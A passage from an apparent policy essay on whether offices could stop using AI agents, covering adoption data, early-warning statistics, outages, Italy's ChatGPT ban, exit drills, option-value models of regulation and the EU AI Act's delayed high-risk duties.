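Both curves pass through both points, so growth may be nearly over or may still be speeding up. A survey halfway between the first two would barely help, because the curves are at 18.4 and 16.2 percent there. A year after the second survey, they would be at 28 and 36 percent, far enough apart to distinguish easily. But by then, an office that stopped hiring at the time of the first survey would have had three years to lose its experienced staff.

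Even the right adoption curve would not show whether anyone could stop using AI, and neither would a sudden change in the rate of adoption. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the old Census series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, but treats the break as exploratory.

Businesses can predict their own adoption of AI fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, around 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). The survey did not cover whether firms would be able to stop using AI once they had adopted it.

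### Wide use can be shallow

The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how deeply they have integrated it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Most of these firms could presumably stop using AI immediately.

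An average can also hide a few people who depend on AI heavily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 percent of US workers use AI for work at least monthly. Only 9 percent of workers say it saves them eight or more hours a week, but this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved, so it would bear most of the lost time if employers took AI away. Time saved is only a rough guide to dependence, since someone who saves eight hours may still be able to do the work without AI.

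The measured rate of AI use also depends on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, and that weighting firms by employment raises the share to 32 percent.

The Census survey comes closest to measuring fallback capacity when it asks businesses whether AI changed their total employment in the last six months. From November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0 percent reported a decrease, 2.3 percent an increase and 95.7 percent no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). This is mildly reassuring, because most businesses had not yet let people go because of AI. But an office can keep the same number of employees while all of them forget how to assess a claim. Lambiotte's model also shows that even knowing both adoption and average skill is not enough to tell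 whether a workforce can go back to working without AI.

### Statistics that warn of tipping points

Scientists who study sudden changes in lakes, climates and animal populations have looked for warnings in how a system recovers from small shocks. A ball in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return and wanders further from the centre, until it no longer returns. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review of the field, calls this loss of recovery speed "critical slowing down".

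A simple model shows what to measure. Suppose that a fraction φ of any deviation from normal remains after a week, and that each week brings a new random shock with variance σ². The variance of the deviations is then

σ²/(1 − φ²)

When φ is 0.5, half of a shock disappears within one week and the variance is 1.33σ². When φ is 0.9, this takes 6.6 weeks and the variance is 5.3σ², four times as large. The correlation between one week's deviation and the next, called autocorrelation, equals φ. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are therefore the two classic early-warning signals that φ is approaching 1, where recovery slows to a stop.

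These signals have sometimes worked. Dakos and colleagues reported in 2008 that slowing had preceded eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) tested the signals in a laboratory, on a device in which heat and sound can reinforce each other until it suddenly becomes very loud. The signals appeared before the transition, and runs without a transition produced no false warnings. But the warning time was shorter when the experimenters changed the conditions faster, so the signals may give little warning for AI, whose prices and abilities change from month to month.

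Early warning signals have a worse record outside the laboratory. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found no usable warning that honey bee colonies would collapse. It cites one study on false alarms about the sudden loss of sea ice and another on the limited value of the signals in data from real lakes.

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) used simulations to measure the trade-off between missing real transitions and raising false alarms. When the method had to catch 90 percent of real transitions, it also raised an alarm in about half of the cases where no transition was coming. If 10 of 100 institutions were approaching a threshold, at these rates 9 of the 10 would get a warning, but so would about 45 of the other 90, so about five out of six warnings would be false.

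Past cases in which warning signs preceded a collapse can also mislead. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and selected those that collapsed by chance. The records of these chance collapses showed much the same statistical patterns as true tipping points. A researcher who looks only at systems that collapsed will therefore find warning signs too easily, just as Fisher and Pry's choice of cases made substitution look more inevitable than it was.

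*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that some sudden changes happen without any slowing beforehand, and that slowing is not always followed by a sudden change. In systems with several interacting variables, the warning signals may appear only very close to the tipping point, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026).

Data series on AI adoption are too short for these methods anyway. The Census Bureau publishes a figure every two weeks, which is unusually frequent, but it collected only about 24 between the last two changes to its question's wording. Analysts usually calculate the statistics in a sliding window, often half the length of the series, which here would be about 12 figures. With a window that short, an estimated autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the estimate could rise to 0.75 by chance.

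The survey's design adds more noise. Each business answers only every twelve weeks, so consecutive readings come from different businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* explains that the bureau also draws a new sample every year, and that a government shutdown stopped collection for six weeks in late 2025. An analyst could mistake the effects of any of these for a change in business behavior. Gallup publishes figures at most a few times a year, and McKinsey's survey of agents is annual.

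An insurer could do better with its own records, which might show every day how many claims its staff complete without an agent. That would be enough data, but the statistics would still mostly detect when the present way of working is becoming unstable, which is different from when it becomes irreversible. In an office that works by hand, they might show that AI use is about to rise sharply, and in an office that relies on AI, that the staff are about to abandon it. When the last experienced handlers retire, the office can no longer return to working by hand, but its reliance on AI becomes more stable, so the statistics may show no slowing.

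### What outages reveal

AI services fail often, and each failure briefly shows how people work without the service. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. In those 22 months, OpenAI's services for developers had 175 disruptions lasting between one hour and a day, and Anthropic's had 303, or about 8 and 14 a month. Not every disruption affects every customer.

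Wu used the registry to study people who run trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain. The bots profit from price gaps between exchanges and from the order in which transactions are processed. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of operators who released a new bot was 33 percent below normal (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 51). It was 34 percent below normal two days later and 23 percent above normal the day after that, though the rebound could be chance. Over the four days, releases fell by about 15 percent.

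Bots that were already running kept trading as usual because they do not call an AI model while they trade. Similarly, a company could keep running AI-written software through an outage but have trouble changing it.

The fall in releases shows that many of these developers use AI, but not that they need it, because someone who expects the service to return by evening has little reason to write the code by hand. Wu also cannot see which developers used AI or whether they switched to a rival service, so the average includes both developers who stopped work and developers who were barely affected.

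By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during its outages, as Wu recounts. They had apparently learned from its suggestions. Staff may learn much less from an agent that does the whole job.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent lower than usual during the outages, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin work. This again measures how many people waited, since investors can usually postpone a trade for a few hours.

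An institution can learn more from its own outages by recording how much work its staff finish by hand before the service returns, though the record will cover only the first few hours without it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A longer interruption began in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the daily work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria, France and Spain, using the public records of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italy's ban had no systematic effect on the total output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less of the routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became more productive.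 In the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10 percent more likely to produce any output on a given day, and the quality of their output improved.

An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had a more alarming headline result. It reported that programmers affiliated with organisations were 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two working days, then quickly recovered. Their total activity did not change. The two versions differ mainly in what they count as output, so anyone measuring the effect of a withdrawal should decide in advance what to count.

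Italy's ChatGPT ban doesn't show that programmers can easily give up AI. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so programmers had had little time to forget how to work without it. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, and rival chatbots stayed available. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians got around the ban with private networks that hide a user's location. Their study covered only the first four working days of the ban, because Easter followed.

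*Beyond Code* (2025) extends the comparison to the weeks after the ban ended, with programmers in France and Portugal as the control group. This design is better for studying the effects of a withdrawal because it can show whether people return to their old habits once they have the tool back.

Investors reacted far more strongly than programmers did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during the ban, shares of Italian firms highly exposed to the technology fell by about 9 percent relative to those of less exposed firms. The fall reflects what investors expected the companies to lose in future, including an advantage over foreign competitors, so it does not show that the companies had trouble doing their work that April.

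### Testing and counting the staff

The most direct way to learn whether people can still do a job without AI is to have them try. An insurer could switch off the agent for randomly chosen claims handlers, give them old claims with known correct answers, and compare their results with those from previous years.

Small declines in skill are hard to detect this way. Even with more than 1,400 examinations, the Polish colonoscopy study could estimate the decline only roughly. An office that tests 50 claims a year would notice only a severe loss of skill. It should also record which handlers did well and whether they still practise.

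A cheaper method is to count, each month, the insurer's handlers who have completed a whole claim without an agent in the past six months, and how many of them could train a beginner. Unlike most other measures, this count can be projected forward. If eight of the office's twelve potential trainers qualify for early retirement next spring, the manager knows a year ahead that only four may remain. But the count covers only people, and even twelve capable handlers can't process claims without agents if nobody has kept their passwords, manuals or access to the old database.

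### Planned withdrawal

In an exit drill, staff work without the agent for a set time while somebody measures how much they get done. The drill tests the people, records and software together.

The nearest published example is *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four days without AI chatbots and similar tools. They had the participants keep diaries and interviewed them afterwards, but did not measure their output.

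The participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI. Some postponed work until the study ended or abandoned the work altogether, and some accepted lower quality, such as emails in imperfect English. One said she would not have taken part if she had had a programming assignment that week. But participants also understood their work better, and two got more help from colleagues than they had from the AI.

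The ten volunteers' behaviour shows how a drill could give a falsely good result, though they were chosen for their heavy use and can't show how a typical office would cope. Managers should time the work instead of asking staff for estimates, count postponed tasks as unfinished, and have someone check quality without knowing whether AI was involved. They should also choose the drill week at random, because a department that sets its own date will choose a quiet week.

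### One drill, three times

An imaginary claims office, smaller than the one described earlier, has 50 handlers and receives 1,000 claims a week. Agents do most of the work. Twice a year, the office chooses ten handlers at random and gives them 200 recent claims to process without agents. The agents have already decided these claims, so no customer has to wait. An outside expert checks the results.

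Each handler has about 30 hours a week for claims. Customers and regulators would tolerate a backlog of up to 6,000 claims. Hiring and training more handlers would take 26 weeks.

| | First drill | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks staff could do without outside help | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Hours per claim | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Wrong decisions in 200 claims | 6 | 10 | 16 |
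| Handlers employed | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| Claims the whole office could finish in a week | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Weeks until the backlog reaches 6,000 | Never | 30 | 15 |

In the first drill, the handlers need 1.5 hours per claim. The 50 handlers have 1,500 hours a week in total, just enough for 1,000 claims, so the office could work without agents indefinitely.

Six months later, 48 handlers have 1,440 hours a week, enough for 800 claims at 1.8 hours each. Without the agents, the backlog would grow by 200 claims a week and reach the limit after 30 weeks. New handlers would be ready after 26, so the office could still withdraw the agents, with four weeks to spare. By the third drill, the backlog would reach the limit after 15 weeks, well before new handlers were ready. The use of agents has then become practically irreversible, unless the insurer can borrow trained staff.

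The manager could have seen this coming, but not far ahead. The office can no longer go back once doing so would add more than about 231 claims a week to the backlog (6,000 divided by 26). If the decline between the first two drills continues at the same rate, the office will reach that point four weeks after the second drill. It could get more notice by running drills every three months or by starting to train people as soon as its staff can no longer keep up with new claims.

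The other rows show different problems. Perhaps the staff failed one task in the second drill because the office had cancelled its subscription to weather records. That is easy to fix, and finding it makes the drill worthwhile. The increase from 6 to 10 wrong decisions could easily be chance, but an increase from 6 to 16 probably is not. A single drill would therefore reveal missing tools, but several are needed to detect a decline in accuracy.

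The calculation leaves out factors that would change the result. Handlers would probably get faster after a few weeks of practice, which would give the office more time. Correcting wrong decisions, or a storm that brings thousands of extra claims, would reduce that time. The ten handlers can also ask colleagues who still have agents, but could not if the whole office stopped using them. At these speeds, the first two drills take 660 hours, or about 1 percent of the handlers' working time in a year.

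### Which test fits which withdrawal

The drill tests whether the insurer could withdraw AI from one task. Staff tests and counts of trained people apply to the same form of withdrawal if they cover that task. National adoption figures and early-warning statistics can't show whether a given institution could manage any of the three forms of withdrawal.

The staff tests don't measure how hard it would be to replace the supplier, since the work would stay automated. To test that, engineers could connect a rival's model to a copy of the system, run it on the same 200 claims and record how long it takes to match the current agent. An outage at one supplier also provides evidence if the office tries to switch to another during it. The Italian ban is mostly evidence about replacing a supplier too, because programmers lost ChatGPT but could still use other AI tools.

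A return to work without AI is the hardest to test. The study by Oh and colleagues comes closest, because its participants gave up all AI tools, but their colleagues kept using them. An insurer also cannot test such a return by adding up the results of separate drills. If the same 20 people are the reserve for both the claims desk and the telephones, each department may pass its own drill even though the insurer could not staff both at once. The insurer would discover this shortage only in a drill where all departments stop using AI on the same day.

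## Should safety standards come before or after wide adoption?

Even an office that holds regular drills may get only weeks of warning before it can no longer work without its agents. Regulators have to decide much earlier, and with less information, whether to set safety standards (rules on how organisations must build, test or use AI systems).

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts one of his examples, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change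 how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, too much else had come to depend on cars.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that they would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it with little difficulty.

The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well, often because new technologies do harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. Even where rules came late, as with car exhaust, they usually caught up. But the article accepts that late rules work only if the damage doesn't become irreversible in the meantime. It finds control hardest where a technology does harm in a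 way scientists hadn't known about, as CFCs did to the ozone layer, or where the technology is vaguely defined, as it considers AI to be.

Nobody can list all the harms that AI agents will cause. But an office loses the ability to work without them in a familiar way, as people retire and nobody trains replacements. A regulator can guard against that loss without predicting why anyone will want to remove the agents.

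### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea that keeping a choice open has a value of its own. In the standard example, a developer can build on wild land later, but nobody can restore the land after building. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in 1994. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two theories are formally equivalent. In both, waiting is valuable only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

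Suppose an insurer can start using an agent now or wait for one period. A harmless agent earns $10 million in each of two periods. The agent has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, in which case using it in the second period earns nothing and does $60 million of damage, including damage to customers. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the agent is harmful.

| Choice | Expected value, millions of dollars |
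|---|---|
| Start now, stopping is free | 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 |
| Start now, stopping costs 30 | 18 − 0.2 × 30 = 12 |
| Start now, stopping is impossible | 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6 |
| Wait, then start only if the agent is harmless | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

If stopping costs *S* million dollars, starting now is worth 18 − 0.2*S* million, which equals the value of waiting when *S* is 50. The insurer should therefore start now if stopping costs less than 50 million. Between 50 and 60 million, it should wait, even though it would still stop if the agent proved harmful. Above 60 million, an insurer that had started would keep using a harmful agent, because stopping would cost more than the damage.

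If the insurer cannot stop once it starts, and must choose today between starting and never starting, it should start, because starting is worth 6 million dollars and never starting is worth nothing. Being able to wait raises the value to 8 million dollars, so the option value is 2 million dollars. An insurer that starts now gives up that option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that Dixit and Pindyck argue investors should count such a loss as part of the cost of investing.

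### When only use reveals the harm

The result changes if the insurer would learn nothing by waiting. Starting now is then best, even if stopping is impossible. Let *v* be the value of using the agent in the second period, which is 10 with probability 0.8 and −60 with probability 0.2. If the insurer learns *v* while it waits, it can start only when *v* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*v*, 0)] = 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it learns nothing, it must decide based on the average, which is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. It would therefore never start after waiting, and waiting is worth max(E[*v*], 0) = 0.

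This conclusion depends on how likely harm is. With a 30 percent chance of harm, starting is worth −1 if the insurer can't stop and 17 if it can stop for free. So when the insurer can discover the harm only by using the agent, whether it should try the agent at all can depend on whether it can stop.

### How fast should an economy adopt AI?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, each sector already using it has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

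A sector should switch once the extra output exceeds μλη times the lasting loss it would suffer if it were stuck, where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive. As μ falls, more sectors should switch, slowly at first and then faster.

In their example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, η is one half, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, that probability falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. By their formula, the first sector should wait about 18 years at the slower rate of improvement and 9 at the faster rate, partly because the new technology starts out no better than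 the old.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology can take longer to adopt fully. This is partly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, and partly because delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

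The exact numbers of years are not very reliable, because they depend heavily on a growth rate that nobody can measure well. The model values a permanent, growing loss at its first-year size divided by the difference between the discount rate (4 percent) and the growth rate. Raising the growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percent therefore raises the value of the same loss from 71 to 500 times its first-year size.

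The finding that companies adopt too early is more robust, because it holds whenever they bear only part of the damage they cause. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) reaches a similar result for human skill. If society values people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems more than each employer does, employers use more AI than is best for everyone. An insurer, for example, has little reason to count the benefit that its trained claims handlers bring to the next company that hires them. The gap between what employers choose and what is best for everyone can widen if their AI use passes a point where the skill collapses.

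Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology or temporarily barring it from the sectors where it could do the most harm. They mention that schools may be unable to roll back language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. The limits that New York and Los Angeles announced in 2026 will test whether schools can do so.

### What if adoption is how society learns?

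Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that harms may not come to light unless people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that harms can be discovered without adoption, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his model, a planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share that has adopted it.

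The table shows the best share to adopt in the first period, assuming a benefit of 10 per period, a harm of 60 per period if AI is harmful, and a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the second period count slightly less. The figures come directly from Gans's payoff equations because the formula for partial adoption in his draft contains an algebraic error.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
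|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 18% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 25% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt AI fully even at a 25 percent probability of harm, because finding out whether it is harmful is worth the risk of one bad period. Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious. But at an 18 percent probability of harm, a planner who would otherwise have avoided AI should adopt it in almost half the economy to learn more, even though adoption there can't be reversed.

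Both kinds of learning matter for AI agents. A laboratory can test whether an agent calculates payments correctly, but only months of real use will show whether handlers stop noticing its mistakes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people as learning both as a technology spreads and as time passes, and a side effect may appear only after enough of both. In the model, nobody can reduce the technology's scale once it has grown, and the company that controls it knows at least as much as the regulator but takes more risk than society would want.

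They find that the policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the growth it would choose if it ran the technology itself. A company that likes risk will usually grow up to the cap. If it grows more slowly, it probably knows something bad, so its caution also benefits everyone else. Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

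Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be. They also assume that all growth is irreversible, so their model can't show what an institution gains by keeping the option to reverse it.

In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. What people learned is a stronger reason than the lack of harm, because a good outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was worth taking. In the worked example, an insurer that starts without being able to stop will be fine 80 percent of the time, even though waiting was the better choice.

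### The case against early standards

An early standard can make a poor rule hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research because the science moved past the law's definitions. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises the European Union's AI Act for relying on fixed categories that presume people can define risks in advance. A rule about what a chatbot may tell customers does little to control an agent that closes their claims. Once auditors and software suppliers have built their procedures around a rule, changing the rule means changing those procedures too.

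Standards can also favour established suppliers. If compliance costs 2 million dollars a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a supplier earning 1 billion and 20 percent for one earning 10 million. Small suppliers may then leave the market, and customers would have fewer alternatives. The Pentagon relied on rival suppliers to replace Claude, so a standard meant to prevent one form of lock-in could worsen another by driving out small suppliers.

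The most obvious drawback of setting standards first is that it delays adoption. In the worked example, waiting gives up 10 of the 18 million dollars when stopping is free. Even the prospect of stricter law can discourage inventors. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent once an extension of product liability became possible. Patents are only a rough measure of what patients lost, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been unsafe.

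These are good reasons to avoid detailed rules about harms that nobody understands yet. They are weaker reasons to have no standards at all, because delaying regulation can also have irreversible effects. The OECD makes this point about climate change. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. Similarly, a regulator that waits for evidence about AI agents loses options if claims offices let their trained staff go while it waits. By then, many companies will also have an interest in opposing new rules.

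### Standards that are easier to correct

A regulator can let an agent spread in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment, a pilot project and waiting, and points out that a company learns from a pilot how AI works in its own organisation while leaving the larger decision open.

A pilot's value depends on what it can reveal. The insurer that can learn only from use and can't stop could try the agent on a tenth of its claims. If the pilot is certain to reveal whether the agent is harmful, its expected value is 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8, compared with 6 for a full start. But if the chance of discovering harm is only 10 percent, as in Gans's model, a pilot that finds no harm lowers the probability of harm only from 20 to about 18 percent. The insurer still shouldn't expand, and the pilot's expected value is just 0.6.

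A pilot with ten claims handlers could show that people lose their skills, since this happens to each person separately, but not what happens if every insurer tries to hire trainers in the same month. A pilot also doesn't preserve the option of going back if the company dismisses the staff it would need to do so.

Expiry dates limit the harm a poor rule can do. If a rule lapses after three years unless the regulator renews it, somebody has to show that it is still useful. But companies may put off complying in the hope that the rule will lapse, as some federal staff put off replacing Claude in the hope of a settlement. An expiry date is also risky for a rule that keeps trained people in their jobs. If such a rule lapses for a year, the people may be gone by the time the regulator restores it. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would be safer for such rules.

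The standard that best fits Collingridge's advice requires institutions to be able to stop using AI agents but lets them choose which agents they use. An insurer, for example, could use any agent from any supplier if it showed that its staff could still process a set share of claims without it. The regulator wouldn't need to know which models will exist in five years or what will go wrong with them.

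A standard that makes it easier to go back can justify faster adoption. Suppose that without such a standard the insurer cannot stop, so its best choice is to wait, which is worth 8 million dollars. If fallback capacity reduces the cost of stopping to 20 million, starting now is worth 18 − 0.2 × 20 = 14 million, and the insurer gains as long as the capacity costs less than 6 million. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives a similar result. If η falls from one half to one quarter in their slower-growth example, full adoption should come after about 34 years instead of 43.

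Croy's main objection to Collingridge is that flexibility costs money, and early in a technology's life nobody can estimate how much is worth buying. If the chance of harm in the worked example were 2 percent instead of 20, the insurer should start at once even if it couldn't stop later, and the same fallback capacity would be worth only 0.8 million dollars. Croy concludes that some of the options under development should be easy to correct, but not necessarily all.

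That limit is sensible. A regulator could require fallback capacity for injury claims or welfare payments but not for meeting notes. The cost is also easier to estimate than Croy feared, because an office knows its wage bill, though the chance of needing the capacity is still a guess.

### If nobody knows where the threshold is

So far we have assumed that the insurer knows whether it will be able to stop. Suppose instead that stopping will turn out to be impossible with probability π and free otherwise. Starting now is then worth 18 − 12π, and waiting is better only if π is above 83 percent. If a harmful agent would do 200 million dollars of damage instead of 60 million, waiting is better once π exceeds 25 percent. The risk of being unable to stop can therefore justify delay, but only if that risk is high or the possible harm is very large.

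Fallback capacity is worth buying at much lower probabilities. If it costs 1 million dollars and lets a trapped insurer stop for 20 million, starting with it is worth (17 − 4π) million dollars, which is more than starting without it whenever π is above 12.5 percent. If the threshold does not exist, the insurer has wasted 1 million dollars, whereas waiting would have cost it 10 million.

A threshold that certainly exists but could be anywhere may be harder to deal with. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every year without a disaster is good news because everyone would notice a disaster. But people may not notice when an office loses the ability to work without its agents, so five years without trouble are not evidence that it still can, unless somebody has tested it.

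A speed limit on adoption helps if regulators combine it with tests. Suppose an office tests itself every six months and may raise the agents' share of its work by at most 10 percentage points between tests. If it passes a threshold in that share, it will be no more than 10 points over when it finds out. Without a limit, the share could rise from 20 to 90 percent between two tests.

But even if a cap keeps the agents' share from growing, experienced staff can still retire. The standard would also have to limit how many trained handlers an office may lose between tests without replacing them.

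## Do current laws act before AI agents are embedded?

Several existing laws and rules affect whether an institution could still withdraw its AI agents. They help most if their duties begin before staff and software have adapted to the agents and if they leave the institution able to stop using them, but few meet both conditions.

### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants, deciding on welfare benefits and judging whether a person can repay a loan.

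A supplier must show that a new high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The supplier has to manage the system's risks, document how the system works and design it so that a person can interrupt it. An institution that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, and must suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

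These duties apply to an agent only if its use is on the list. The list includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals but not paying claims for spoiled food, so the duties would not apply to the imaginary claims office. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that the Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

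The preamble to the amendment gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Starting on time would therefore have made compliance much more expensive. This is a fair point, because a supplier can't easily prove that a system is accurate enough when nobody has settled how to measure accuracy.

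The European Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the standards. Duties for the listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were available, and duties for products twelve months after, according to the law firm CMS. The dates now in law would have been the latest possible start dates. If the Commission had confirmed the standards in January 2027, the duties for listed uses would have begun that July. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but can't be brought forward if the standards are ready early.

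### A system launched a month before the deadline

The delay matters more because Article 111 of the Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Suppose a company launches an AI agent that assesses loan applications from individuals. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that this use is high-risk. The first lender starts using the agent on 2 November 2027. A rival launches a similar agent two months later.

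| | Agent launched on 2 November 2027 | Agent launched on 2 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First lender | No high-risk duties | Duties from the first day |
| Another lender that buys the same agent in 2029 | No high-risk duties | Duties from the first day |
| After a significant redesign in 2030 | Duties apply | Duties continue |
| Version for a public loan agency | Duties by 2 August 2030 | Duties from the first day |

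The second lender is exempt because the amendment counts from the day the first unit of a type and model went on the market. The Act's bans, such as the one on certain manipulative systems, still apply to both agents. But the first agent could become embedded in lenders' work over years without ever having to meet the high-risk requirements.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's preamble equates this with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the supplier did not plan for when it first assessed the system and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. That definition fits an exempt agent badly because the agent may never have had that assessment. Suppliers replace language models often, so if regulators count a new underlying model as a significant change, many exemptions will probably end within a year or two.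 If they don't, an exemption could still apply after most of the staff who remember the old way of working have left.

The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave existing systems unchanged. A supplier that would have to spend 2 million euros on compliance after a redesign will put off any redesign worth less than that. A lender that replaces an exempt agent with a newer one takes on new duties, which add slightly to the cost of switching.

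Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected that the delay and Article 111 together would let systems launched before December 2027 escape the Act indefinitely. Article 111 originally exempted only systems launched before August 2026, but the amendment moved that cut-off to December 2027 when it delayed the duties. Lawmakers could have avoided much of this problem by keeping the old cut-off and requiring systems launched in the intervening 16 months to comply by December 2027.

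Suppliers could reply that without the exemption they would have had to design products for standards that did not exist yet, and that product laws often spare goods already on sale. But Parliament and the Council set a deadline for public authorities, so they evidently thought older systems could eventually be brought into line. A similar deadline for private lenders would have given suppliers time to comply without making the exemption permanent.

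Even when the duties apply, they do little to ensure that an institution can work without its agent. A lender must be able to interrupt its agent, but it need not employ anyone who can assess a loan application once the agent has stopped. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff skills. Institutions used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Neither version covers the ability to work without AI.

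### Exit plans for banks and insurers

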